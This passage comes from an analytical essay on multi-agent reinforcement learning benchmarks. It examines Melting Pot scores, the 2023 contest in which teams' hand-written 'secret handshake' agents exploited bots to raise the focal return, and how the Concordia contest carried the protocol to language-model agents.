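| Prosocial A3C | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| OPRE | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | – | 14.9 | 6.5 |

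Prosocial OPRE did best of these agents at Stag Hunt in self-play. But with bots that hunt hare as co-players, it earned only 2.4, compared with 1.3 for an agent acting at random.

Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents trained only with cooperators, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. This fits the result with hare bots, since an agent that keeps playing stag earns nothing from them. But the prosocial agents also did much worse than the selfish ones among stag bots, where cooperating is the right choice. The explanation also can't apply to *Bach or Stravinsky*, which has no defectors.

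The prisoner's dilemma shows the same pattern. In self-play, prosocial A3C earned 20.0 and selfish A3C 7.1. When two of the eight players were bots that defect, prosocial A3C fell to 6.3, slightly below selfish A3C's 7.4. It fell furthest behind when a single agent visited seven bots that always cooperate, earning 5.7 while selfish A3C earned 30.9.

The payoffs alone can't produce a gap that large. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3, so the selfish visitor must also have had several times as many encounters. This may be because of how the game removes players. After an encounter, the player with the lower reward leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player who started the encounter stays and the other leaves. After meeting a cooperator, a defector therefore always stays, while another cooperator stays only if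 it started the encounter. In training, a prosocial agent had little incentive to be the one that stayed, because it received the group's average reward either way. This may also be why the prosocial agents did badly among stag bots, but Leibo and colleagues report no test of this explanation.

The prosocial agents also scored lower partly because they were trained for a different goal from the one the test measures, so some of their deficit would remain even if they adapted perfectly to strangers. When a prosocial agent cooperates with a cooperating bot, the bot gets 3 points instead of 0. The agent's training rewarded this, but the focal per-capita return doesn't include the bot's points.

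*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives better support for the claim that cooperators trained together are easy to exploit. In its negotiation game, two agents divide items they value differently, and neither leaves the game after a bad deal. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well with each other, but they did not retaliate when selfish agents trained with the same algorithm exploited them.

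In 2022, prosocial agents were among the best at both Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues don't explain the reversal for Stag Hunt. All three 2021 Stag Hunt scenarios were in visitor mode, but two of the eight scenarios in the new eight-player version have five focal players and three bots, so the focal players can cooperate mostly among themselves, which would favour prosocial agents. The learning algorithms had also changed, so the new scenarios may not fully explain the reversal.

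### Clean Up and the chemistry games

In *Clean Up*, all three selfish groups earned 0.0 in self-play. The prosocial groups earned 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play, and Agapiou and colleagues found the same in 2022.

The conclusion needs some qualification, because self-play couldn't show how well selfish agents had learned to collect apples. Selfish OPRE and A3C agents both scored zero among themselves because nobody kept the river clean. When three selfish OPRE agents joined four bots that mostly clean, they earned 330.6 each, more than the 290.7 earned by prosocial OPRE agents, while selfish A3C agents earned only 91.5 in their place.

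The prosocial agents' success also depended on their co-players. Prosocial V-MPO scored 188.6 in self-play but 13.5 in universalization mode, probably because some agents had specialized in cleaning and others in eating.

The most extreme case is *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, the game whose specialised OPRE agents relied on one another. They earned 237.9 in self-play and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, but copies of a single OPRE agent earned 1.5. V-MPO fell from 185.6 in self-play to 6.9 with copies. In the other chemistry game, *Branched Chain Reaction*, V-MPO earned 177.6 in self-play and 138.0 with copies, so the same algorithm can produce specialists in one game and generalists in another. This difference would not have been visible from the self-play scores or the scores with bots.

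### What can cause a low score with bots

A gap between self-play and test scores could have at least three causes besides a difference in goals. The agents may have failed to generalize to new partners, which the test is meant to measure. They may never have learned the game properly. Or the bots may be harder to earn rewards with, so even the best response to them scores lower.

Separating these requires a reference agent that has trained with the bots, like Carroll and colleagues' gold standard. If that agent also scores low, the bots themselves probably limit the return. If it scores high, and the agents under test do well in self-play but badly with the bots, they have failed to generalize. If they do badly in self-play as well, they may simply be bad at the game, although a social dilemma can also ruin the self-play score of capable agents, as in *Clean Up*. Melting Pot's exploiters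 allow a rough version of this comparison:

| Scenario | A3C in self-play | A3C with the bots | Exploiter with the bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Territory: Rooms*, one visitor among eight aggressive bots | 236.3 | 27.3 | 273.4 |
| *Collaborative Cooking: Impassable*, three focal players and one bot | 0.0 | 0.2 | 34.0 |
| *Bach or Stravinsky*, visiting Stravinsky bots | 10.8 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

*Territory: Rooms* shows the clearest failure to generalize. Each player starts in its own room and earns rewards from the walls it claims. The A3C agents had learned to do this peacefully, and copies of one agent playing together earned 230.2. Among bots that invade and destroy territory, the agents lost almost everything, although the exploiter's score shows that a visitor can do very well among these bots.

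The cooking agents are a different case. They had not learned to cook at all, so there was nothing to generalize.

In *Bach or Stravinsky*, A3C's return fell by 9.1 points, and both the bots and the agents' habits seem to have contributed. If the exploiter's return of 6.5 is close to the best possible with these bots, then 4.3 points of the fall were unavoidable and the other 4.8 were due to A3C's poor reply. The exploiter may not have found the best reply, in which case A3C's poor reply accounts for more of the fall. Selfish A3C and selfish OPRE both did far better with Bach bots than with Stravinsky bots, perhaps because their groups had settled on Bach in training.

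In *Commons Harvest: Open*, the sixteen players of a prosocial V-MPO group earned 65.7 each in self-play. They earned 24.5 when overharvesting bots replaced two of them, and 13.4 when bots replaced six. Selfish V-MPO agents earned about 16 in all three cases, so the prosocial agents went from far ahead to slightly behind. Some of the loss was surely unavoidable, but the selfish exploiters in this game are not a reliable guide to how much.

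Self-play return is always zero in zero-sum games, so it can't show how well the agents play. The three algorithms lost to one team of bots in *Capture the Flag* by 12.3 to 12.8 points, while the exploiters lost by only 1.8. The agents could have been weak players in general, or strong players that had adapted too closely to one another.

Exploiters also have an unfair advantage because each one trains on a single scenario, with the same bots it is tested with. An agent meeting those bots for the first time has to spend part of the episode identifying what kind they are. A fairer comparison would be with agents trained with all of a game's bots in random order, which would have experience of every kind of co-player but no way to predict which kind came next.

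Agapiou and colleagues also saved the agents at intervals during training and tested each saved version with the bots. If the test score falls while the self-play score is still rising, the agents are probably overfitting to one another. If both scores stay near those of random play, the agents probably haven't learned the game.

### Later work that ran the test scenarios

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the protocol in *RPM* to test a new training method called ranked policy memory. It saves earlier versions of the agents and ranks them by how much reward they received. In some training episodes, agents of different ranks play together, so the learners gain experience with weak and strong partners without seeing the test bots.

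The ranks matter because most of the saved agents are beginners. When the researchers drew from the memory without using ranks, the return in a *Pure Coordination* scenario fell from 0.76 to 0.22. Across six scenarios, each from a different game, they report an average improvement of up to about 402% over MAPPO, a common algorithm for training groups of agents.

That percentage is a poor measure of how well the agents played. In the Stag Hunt scenario, where one visitor meets seven stag bots, they earned about 14. In 2021, A3C had earned 34.2 in a scenario with the same description, and even prosocial OPRE had earned 16.4. The new agents' best returns in training were also only a little above 14, so they lost almost nothing when they met the bots, but they had not learned the game as well as A3C had. They trained for 200 million frames, much less than the agents of 2021, so this isn't a fair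 comparison of the methods. But the results show that agents can do almost as well in the test as in training and still play poorly. Qiu and colleagues also found that agents that played poorly in training did poorly in the test, sometimes no better than random.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also tested one scenario in each of these six games. Its agent, MRDG, looks up what other players did in similar situations and uses this to set part of its network. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over four runs of 500 million frames each.

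| Game | Ranked policy memory | MRDG |
|---|---|---|
| *Chicken* | 27 ± 5 | 34 ± 7 |
| *Clean Up* | 152 ± 43 | 233 ± 29 |
| *Pure Coordination* | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma* | 9.8 ± 1.37 | 12.3 ± 0.56 |
| *Rationalizable Coordination* | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 2.06 ± 0.25 |
| *Stag Hunt* | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 14.6 ± 1.3 |

MRDG has the higher mean in every game, most convincingly in *Clean Up* and the prisoner's dilemma. Its lead in *Stag Hunt* is smaller than the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues had reported 0.76 for their own method in *Pure Coordination*, so MRDG has no advantage in that game if both teams used the same scenario.

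Testing one scenario per game also defeats much of the protocol's purpose. A single scenario can't show whether a population performs well both as a majority and as a minority, and it may happen to favor the behavior one method tends to produce.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports the highest score relative to the version 2.0 baselines, though only for *Commons Harvest: Open*, a seven-player game in that version. Its training method encourages reciprocity by making an agent more likely to help a co-player when their dealings have gone better than expected, and more likely to hurt it when they have gone worse. The researchers ran both of the game's test scenarios with five copies of their agent and two bots. Their agent averaged 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, while no other agent averaged more than 0.94. In the recorded games, its copies kept more of the apple patches alive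 for longer.

The size of the lead is less certain. The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged three runs for each baseline. Also, the exploiter should score 1 on this scale, but no agent in the table averages 1, so the scale can't be exactly as described.

Teams in the 2023 competition also ran test scenarios. *Beyond the high score* estimates a mean score of 1.20 for 26 of their entries, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best version 2.0 baseline.

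### Later work that used only the games

Other researchers use Melting Pot as a collection of games and leave out the bots. Toledo and Prorok (2024) say in *CoDreamer* that they trained and evaluated their agents only on the original games because they wanted to study cooperation, not social generalization. They chose four games, including *Daycare* and two cooking games, and gave every player the group's total reward, which removes any conflict of interest. Their agents also exchange messages during play, which would not be possible with Melting Pot's bots.

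*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports results on three "Melting Pot scenarios", including *Clean Up*, and one version of its new method gets 100% on all of them. These appear to be returns from training, with no unfamiliar co-players. That is a reasonable use of the suite, but the results are not Melting Pot scores in the original sense. The percentages also seem to be relative to the other methods, since the worst method gets 0% in every game. A score of 100% would then mean only that no other method in the comparison did better.

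*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the software to build maps for foraging experiments and tracks the agents' returns during training.

Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, keeps two personalities out of training for the test, rather than co-players. Hong trains a single policy to act out different written personalities, for use in video games, and then checks whether a program can identify the personality from the agent's behaviour. In three Melting Pot games, including *Clean Up*, the program picked the right one of twelve personalities 3.4 to 4.9 times as often as chance. It never ranked the right one first for the two kept out of training.

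Newer suites for social dilemmas have also returned to older measures. *SocialJax* (2025) trains standard algorithms on its games and uses Schelling diagrams to check that the games are dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) draws the same diagrams using a language model, GPT-6-Luna, instead of trained policies. The researchers tell some copies of the model to care about the whole group and others only about their own score. This is much quicker than training cooperators and defectors separately, but it makes the diagrams depend on how the model interprets its instructions. For example, the selfish copies may still clean the river if they predict that doing so will get them more apples.

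## What happened when teams competed on the score

Most researchers who ran Melting Pot's test scenarios wanted to check their own training methods. In autumn 2023, a contest that was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, offered teams prizes based on the test score itself, which gave them a reason to look for anything that would raise it. Trivedi and colleagues, who organised the contest, report that it attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. First prize was $5,000.

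### The rules

The contest used four games from version 2.0: the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, *Clean Up* with seven players, *Territory: Rooms* with nine and *Allelopathic Harvest* with sixteen. Each team submitted a population for each game. A population could be a single policy, with copies of it filling all the focal places. The agents could not send each other messages, but the rules let them signal through their actions.

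The organisers wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare". They took social welfare to be the total reward of all the players, including the bots. But they ranked teams by focal per-capita return, which excludes the bots' rewards. To connect the two, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare. These scenarios didn't necessarily require an agent to promote welfare to score well, but the Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the sponsors, wrote in *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023) that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to get a high return.

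| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden, including the 12 from the practice phase | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams had the code for the public scenarios and descriptions of the bots. They could use these scenarios however they liked, even for training, which Melting Pot's usual protocol forbids. One team trained with the public bots but found that the bots helped little and slowed training, so it left them out of its final method.

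The practice phase lasted ten days. Teams could not see the new bots, but they received scores and could change their agents in response. AIcrowd had announced that teams could submit twice a day and that the practice scenarios would resemble the final ones. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the 12 practice scenarios were themselves part of the final set, so teams had already received feedback from nearly a quarter of it. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best result counted. Eight of the weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario in the final, according to *Beyond the high score*.

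A score of 1 in a scenario meant matching the best version 2.0 baseline there. The best baseline varied between scenarios, so averaging 1 was harder than matching any single baseline's average. Eight teams averaged above 1 in every phase, although Trivedi and colleagues don't say whether they were the same eight. The number may have held steady because the leading agents coped well with unfamiliar bots, or because the hidden bots were much like the public ones.

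### The winning entry

The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no machine learning and wrote a program for each game by hand. Trivedi and colleagues attribute its success largely to repeated refinement, since a developer could watch a program play, find a weakness and fix it. They think trained agents might have done better if the games had been harder for people to understand. Melting Pot's designers had intended to compare learning algorithms, but in this contest much of the adaptation to unfamiliar co-players came from people who had read what the public bots do.

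In *Territory: Rooms*, players use one beam to claim walls, which earn them rewards, and can use another to break walls and permanently remove other players. Each Marlshmallows agent began by turning round and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent classified that neighbour as a bot.

An agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a greeting for later meetings. When two of its agents saw each other for the first time, each fired the claiming beam. The agents also counted how often each player fired it. None of them needed to greet more than eight times, once for each other player, so any player who fired the beam more often than that had to be a bot.

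Once they had identified their neighbours, the agents targeted walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach more such walls. They attacked any bot they could reach while staying out of its line of fire. They took advantage of the delay between a bot's shots, and they retreated when injured or while their own beam recharged.

The *Clean Up* agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others in the line became full-time apple pickers. Any agent that hadn't reached the wall in time also became a cleaner. A cleaner went to pick apples if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it had recently seen enough other players in the water. It went back to cleaning if it had seen no apples for three steps.

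Identical agents can avoid Melting Pot's penalty for a fixed division of labour by all following the same rule for sharing out the jobs once the episode starts. But people wrote that rule and gave it only to the team's own agents. If the bots cleaned the river, the agents could also leave that job to them.

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the agents picked ripe berries, replanted other berries red when they saw no ripe ones, and fired at green players within range. The team also submitted a version that preferred green berries.

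The prisoner's dilemma program could not recognise other agents running the same program. It collected red tokens, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when it could see no red. Its agents therefore mostly defected against everyone, including each other, much like population B in the worked example. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight entries, and the contest winner ranked last in this game.

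### Secret handshakes

Two of the other leading teams also taught their agents to recognise each other. In *Clean Up*, monkey_king's agents met by the river within the first 30 steps, formed a line and divided the jobs according to how many of them had arrived. In *Territory*, rookie's agents began by colouring only the middle of the wall on each side. Rookie also planned to mark its agents in *Allelopathic Harvest* by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered this only on the last day, and did badly in that game.

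In the prisoner's dilemma, the teams rookie and MeltingTeam each wanted their own agents to cooperate with one another and defect against the bots, or at least cooperate less with them. Neither team found a reliable way to tell its own agents from the bots. MeltingTeam instead trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, because this usually gave a higher focal return than defecting against everyone.

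Evolutionary theorists have long studied this idea, which *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) calls a secret handshake. The paper considers a population stuck in an inefficient pattern of behaviour. A mutant carries a signal that doesn't itself reduce its fitness, and looks for the same signal in others. It behaves more efficiently with fellow mutants and follows the existing pattern with everyone else, so it loses nothing when it meets them. The handshake loses its value if outsiders learn to imitate it, but Melting Pot's bots don't learn.

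Computer tournaments also provide a precedent. In 2004 and 2005, organisers recreated Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, with occasional random errors in the players' moves, and let each researcher enter several programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how their team of programs won both tournaments with random errors. The programs opened each match with a pre-arranged sequence of moves. Ordinary team members cooperated with each other if they recognised the sequence and defected against outsiders. They also let one member, the team leader, exploit them so that it would finish first. In 2004, the winning leader scored 13% more than the next competitor.

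Players lost points on the opening moves, so a long sequence could do more harm than good. But a short one was easier to confuse with an outsider's moves or to spoil with a random error. Rogers and colleagues therefore used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even if some of it is wrong. By 2005, many other researchers were entering teams, and members of different teams took three of the top four places in a separate tournament that had no random errors.

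### What the organisers found

Trivedi and colleagues examined the behaviour of the 12 highest-ranked entries. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was particularly severe with hand-written programs. In one *Territory* game, two focal agents together removed the only bot and then shared the land.

Trivedi and colleagues don't say what kind of bot this was, which affects how bad the behaviour looks. Two of the public *Territory* scenarios have a single bot, which is aggressive in one and does nothing in the other. Removing the aggressive bot could be self-defence, but removing the idle one is just taking its land. The winning program, as its developers describe it, didn't distinguish between aggressive and idle bots.

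In a *Clean Up* game, the bots would clean if a focal agent started cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the bots to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples. Trivedi and colleagues note that this kind of coordination isn't necessarily antisocial. The river still gets cleaned, though the bots do the unrewarded work of cleaning it.

The organisers drew three lessons:

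1. Hand-written programs overfit to the focal players' reward more than learned policies did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they had not allowed for people writing programs that did.
2. Ranking teams within each game would have kept uneven teams from winning. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones, and more varied scenarios would have helped.
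3. Using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

The contrast between hand-written and learned policies may come more from each team's goals than from learning. Learned policies can attack bots too if their developers reward it. Team Tess-v1, which used reinforcement learning, gave its *Territory* agents 1 point for removing another player and 0.75 for claiming a wall. MeltingTeam also rewarded its *Territory* agents for firing at others.

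Leibo et al. and Agapiou et al. had both proposed a suitable extra measure, the bots' mean reward, but the organisers did not use it for the ranking.

### Why the score favours looking after one's own

The worked example can show how much a handshake is worth. Of its three original populations, A always cooperates, B always defects, and G cooperates with each partner until that partner defects. We now add a fourth population, K, whose members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. We assume for now that they recognise each other instantly.

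With six focal players and two defecting bots, a member of K gets 3 points a round from each of the five other members and 1 from each bot, so it averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 7 = 2.43. With one other member and six players that always cooperate, it averages (3 + 6 × 5) / 7 = 4.71. With one other member and six bots that play like G, it gets 1.4 from each bot, as B does, and averages (3 + 6 × 1.4) / 7 = 1.63.

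| Mean over the three scenarios | A | B | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal players' reward | 2.71 | 2.26 | 2.80 | 2.92 |
| Bots' reward | 3.48 | 1.85 | 2.45 | 1.85 |
| Reward of all eight players | 2.90 | 1.95 | 2.71 | 2.35 |

K has the highest focal return, although it treats the bots exactly as B does. This treatment shows up in the bots' reward but not in self-play or universalization mode. K scores 3 in both, the same as A and G, because its members meet only each other. Asking "what if everyone behaved like that?" therefore makes K look good, even though it treats outsiders badly.

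K does well because of how the score is calculated. If a focal player defects against a cooperating bot, it gains 2 points and the bot loses 3, but the score includes only the gain. If it defects against a cooperating focal player, the score includes both, and the total falls by 1. To maximise the focal per-capita return, an agent should value other focal players' rewards as much as its own and ignore the bots' rewards. Whenever this means treating the two groups differently, a handshake can raise the score.

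However, K leads G only because of the unconditional cooperators. Without them, K would average 2.03 and G 2.70. If the other two scenarios have equal weight, K comes out ahead when the unconditional cooperators count for more than about 28% of the total. B, which has no handshake, needs them to count for slightly more than half.

Recognizing teammates also usually lowers a team's score. Suppose K's members identify each other by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. This distinguishes them from all the bots in the example, since none of the bots opens with those two moves. But K's members then lose points in the first round when they play each other, and give some up to the bots in the second. K's average falls to 2.76, just below G's. In *Territory*, the handshake lowered the score much less, because firing the claiming beam at nearby walls is useful anyway.

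### A closer look at the entries' abilities

*Beyond the high score* profiles the abilities of 26 entries, starting from 16 labels that Trivedi and colleagues used for the cooperative demands of each final scenario. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also matched each other. After removing these duplicates, the paper kept only the labels associated with lower scores, because a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

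The model's prediction for an entry's average score in scenario i is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right]$$

$\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if scenario i includes demand j and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is the entry's base chance of success when the demand is absent. Rescaled scores run from 0 to 1.

The highest-scoring Marlshmallows entry has a base chance of 0.837, a visitor ability of 0.974 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. For one of the entries from the team numbered 4, the same figures are 0.806, 0.518 and 0.834. Putting them into the formula gives these predictions:

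| | None of the seven demands | Visitor only | Reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The two entries have nearly opposite strengths. The winner does well as a visitor and badly where a scenario calls for reciprocity. Its ability as a visitor may not be prosocial, because a visitor can get a high focal return by either fitting in with its hosts or exploiting them, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

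*Beyond the high score* also reports that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did better when none of the seven demands was present. The base chances ranged only from about 0.76 to 0.85, but the formula multiplies seven of them together in a scenario with no demands, which gives predicted scores of 0.15 to 0.32. The researchers suggest that the leading teams, including some that used learning, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. They see this as a weakness in the contest that teams may have exploited.

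The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the base chance also affects the predictions for scenarios with demands, since each demand replaces only one of the seven factors. An entry that is better at the games will tend to get a higher base chance, regardless of where its extra points come from.

The choice of labels may also have pushed the result in this direction. The researchers dropped six labels that were not associated with lower scores among the stronger entries, so a scenario with none of the remaining labels may still require cooperation. If the stronger entries were good at meeting a particular demand, they could have scored high enough in scenarios with that demand for its label to be dropped. The model would then count their success as part of the base chance instead of as a cooperative ability.

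The model has few scenarios for some of the demands, and the researchers acknowledge that it also ignores which game a scenario belongs to. In an earlier analysis, Trivedi and colleagues found that the most useful features for predicting a score were whether the focal players were visitors and whether the game was *Clean Up* or *Territory*. Some of the estimated abilities may therefore reflect skill at one game. For example, the winner's low reciprocity may partly reflect its poor results in the prisoner's dilemma, where it mostly defected.

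The profiles are therefore only weak evidence that the leading teams won mainly where cooperation didn't matter. The recordings and the bots' low rewards are more direct evidence that the score was a poor measure of the organisers' goal.

### Where the fault lies

The unfamiliar partners seem to have contributed least to the contest's problems. Without these bots, nobody could have seen how the winning agents treat agents they hadn't trained with. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* explains that the organisers' next contest, for language-model agents, also used unfamiliar partners, so they evidently still believed in this part of the test.

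When a scenario mixes strangers with copies of the same agent, the copies can recognise and favour each other. Scenarios with a single focal player would remove this opportunity but would not prevent exploitation. A lone member of K would behave like B and collect 5 points a round from each unconditional cooperator.

The similarity between the public and final scenarios probably mattered more. It helped people who wrote programs for particular kinds of bot, as did the feedback from 12 of the final scenarios. More varied bots would have made such programs harder to write, but handshakes would still have worked with any bot that didn't happen to perform them.

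More bots that can punish exploitation would have helped. If bots that play like G replaced the unconditional cooperators in the worked example, K's average would drop from 2.92 to 1.90, while G's would stay at 2.80. Retaliation can't protect every bot, though, because a bot in *Territory* can't retaliate once it has been removed.

The main fault seems to be the choice of whose reward to count. It gave teams a reason to benefit their own agents at the bots' expense, and would have done so even with completely new bots. The 2004 and 2005 tournaments support this, since teams there used the same trick against programs they had never seen.

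Counting everyone's reward equally would have created a different problem, because a population can score well by being exploited. In the worked example, A comes first partly because the defecting bots earn so much by exploiting A. The organisers wanted agents that cooperate without being too easy to exploit, which describes G better than A. G comes first if testers keep the focal return as the main score but disqualify populations that leave cooperative bots worse off than G does. The organisers would then have to decide how much harm is acceptable and which bots deserve protection.

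The contest results can't show how much each fault contributed, because every team was scored the same way on the same scenarios. Ranking the existing entries by the bots' reward as well would show which of them did well without harming others. The winner under different rules would still be unknown, since the teams would have written and trained their agents differently.

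## How the Concordia contest carried the protocol to language agents

In 2024, many of the same organisers held another NeurIPS contest, this time for agents built on language models. The proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, describes it as "building on the success of the Melting Pot contest". Of the 14 organisers listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's contest page, nine had co-written the report on the 2023 contest, and five had co-written the original Melting Pot paper. Chandler Smith, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

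### A game run by a language model

Concordia is a software library for simulating groups of people or other agents. DeepMind researchers introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). It works like a tabletop role-playing game, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. Language models play both roles. An agent receives a description of its situation in ordinary language and writes what it will attempt. In a simulated physical world, the game master then checks whether the action is plausible and describes its effects.

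The rules of a Melting Pot game are written entirely in code, whereas Concordia's can be looser. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain that designers assemble the game master from components that combine Python code with calls to a language model. Designers can write a rule in code, leave the outcome to the model, or do something in between. For example, code could calculate the day's wages while the model generates a crowd's reaction to a speech.

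Designers assemble the agents in the same way. In an example on the code page for Google DeepMind's *Concordia* library, the agents answer three questions before they act: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what that kind of person does in that kind of situation.

### What the contest kept

Smith and colleagues separate the substrate from the background population, as Melting Pot does. They write a scenario as

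$$G = \langle E, \rho, m \rangle$$

where E is the substrate, ρ is the bots' strategy and m is the mode, resident or visitor. The organisers based the bots on what they considered common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

Unfamiliar co-players were still central to the Concordia contest. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from the MIT research centre CBMM, called for agents that could role-play people who need to cooperate "in groups that also contain strangers". Teams could test an agent once a day on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios.

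Smith and colleagues justify the two modes with ideas from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a group's behaviour can survive newcomers who behave differently. A resident scenario with uncooperative bots tests whether cooperation among the focal players withstands a few defectors, while one with cooperative bots tests whether it stays stable. A visitor scenario with cooperative bots tests whether a newcomer can recognise and adopt its hosts' conventions.

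### One model and many settings

In Melting Pot, developers train a population of agents for each game. In the Concordia contest, every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the scaffolding, which is the code around the model. If o is what the agent observes and f is the scaffolding, then the agent's policy is

$$\pi \equiv \mathrm{LLM}(f(o))$$

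The scaffolding can store memories, do arithmetic, or send the model several questions before the agent acts, but the number of model calls per step is limited. Each team submitted one agent for all five games.

The organisers required every team to use the same model, Gemma 2, so that teams with more money could not gain an advantage by using a stronger one. Differences between entries therefore come from their scaffolding. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it changes what counts as unfamiliar. The Melting Pot agents of 2021 had practised each game for a billion steps, so only their co-players were new. Gemma 2 had no such practice, but its training text must have included plenty about strikes, haggling and the prisoner's dilemma.

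Smith and colleagues report results with a single model, so the bots and the game master presumably ran on Gemma 2 as well. If so, the unfamiliar co-players shared many of the focal agent's habits of language and reasoning. People, or agents built on a different model, might be harder to deal with.

The Concordia organisers also varied the time and place of each story and the number of players. Each copy of an agent played a character with its own memories, personality and social position, which the team could not know in advance. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

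### The strike game

One of the five substrates, *Labor Collective Action*, is about a strike. The story involves workers, a labour organiser, a boss and wage cuts. In each round, workers choose whether to strike or to work and earn their wages. If enough strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages, which benefits everyone, including those who kept working. The game lasts several days, so workers can change their strategies, build reputations and influence one another.

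Striking is like cleaning the river in *Clean Up*, because it hurts the individual and helps the group. But a strike needs a minimum number of people. Suppose there are five workers and it takes three strikers to make the boss give in. If only one other worker is on strike, joining costs a day's pay and achieves nothing that day. If three others are on strike, they don't need a fourth. Joining makes the difference only when exactly two others are striking.

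A worker therefore has to predict what the others will do or persuade them to do something else. Workers in the strike game can argue with one another, whereas the agents in *Clean Up* could influence one another only through their actions. The designers labelled the strike game as requiring persuasion, calculation and the discouragement of antisocial behaviour. They define discouraging antisocial behaviour as recognising uncooperative actions and punishing them appropriately.

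In resident mode, copies of one entry outnumber the bots and have to keep the strike going even if a few bots won't join. In visitor mode, the entry is in the minority and has to work out whether the bots are likely to strike.

The other four games also give players something to gain by agreeing:

- In *Haggling*, two to four merchants in a place called Fruitville bargain over prices.
- In *Pub Coordination*, friends want to go to the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may be unexpectedly closed.
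- In *Reality Show*, contestants talk and then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.
- In *State Formation*, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to satisfy influential people at home.

### Two versions of the score

The 2023 contest had rewarded teams for exploiting bots. For 2024, the organisers aimed to choose scenarios where an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. As an exception, they added uncooperative bots to a few of the final scenarios to see whether agents would adapt.

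Smith and colleagues also define a new score based on the proportion of all players in a scenario, including bots, that play jointly cooperative strategies. This avoids weighing one player's welfare against another's. Someone first has to decide which strategies are cooperative, as with the payoff matrices of 2017.

The earlier worked example shows what such a score would reward. Suppose that unconditional cooperators (A) and conditional cooperators (G) both count as cooperative, and that defectors (B) don't. The simple proportion of cooperative players is then:

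| Scenario | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six focal players, two defecting bots | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two focal players, six unconditional cooperators | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two focal players, six bots that play like G | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

B comes last in every scenario, even among the unconditional cooperators, where it had the highest focal return. But A and G always tie, so an agent gets no credit for protecting itself against defectors.

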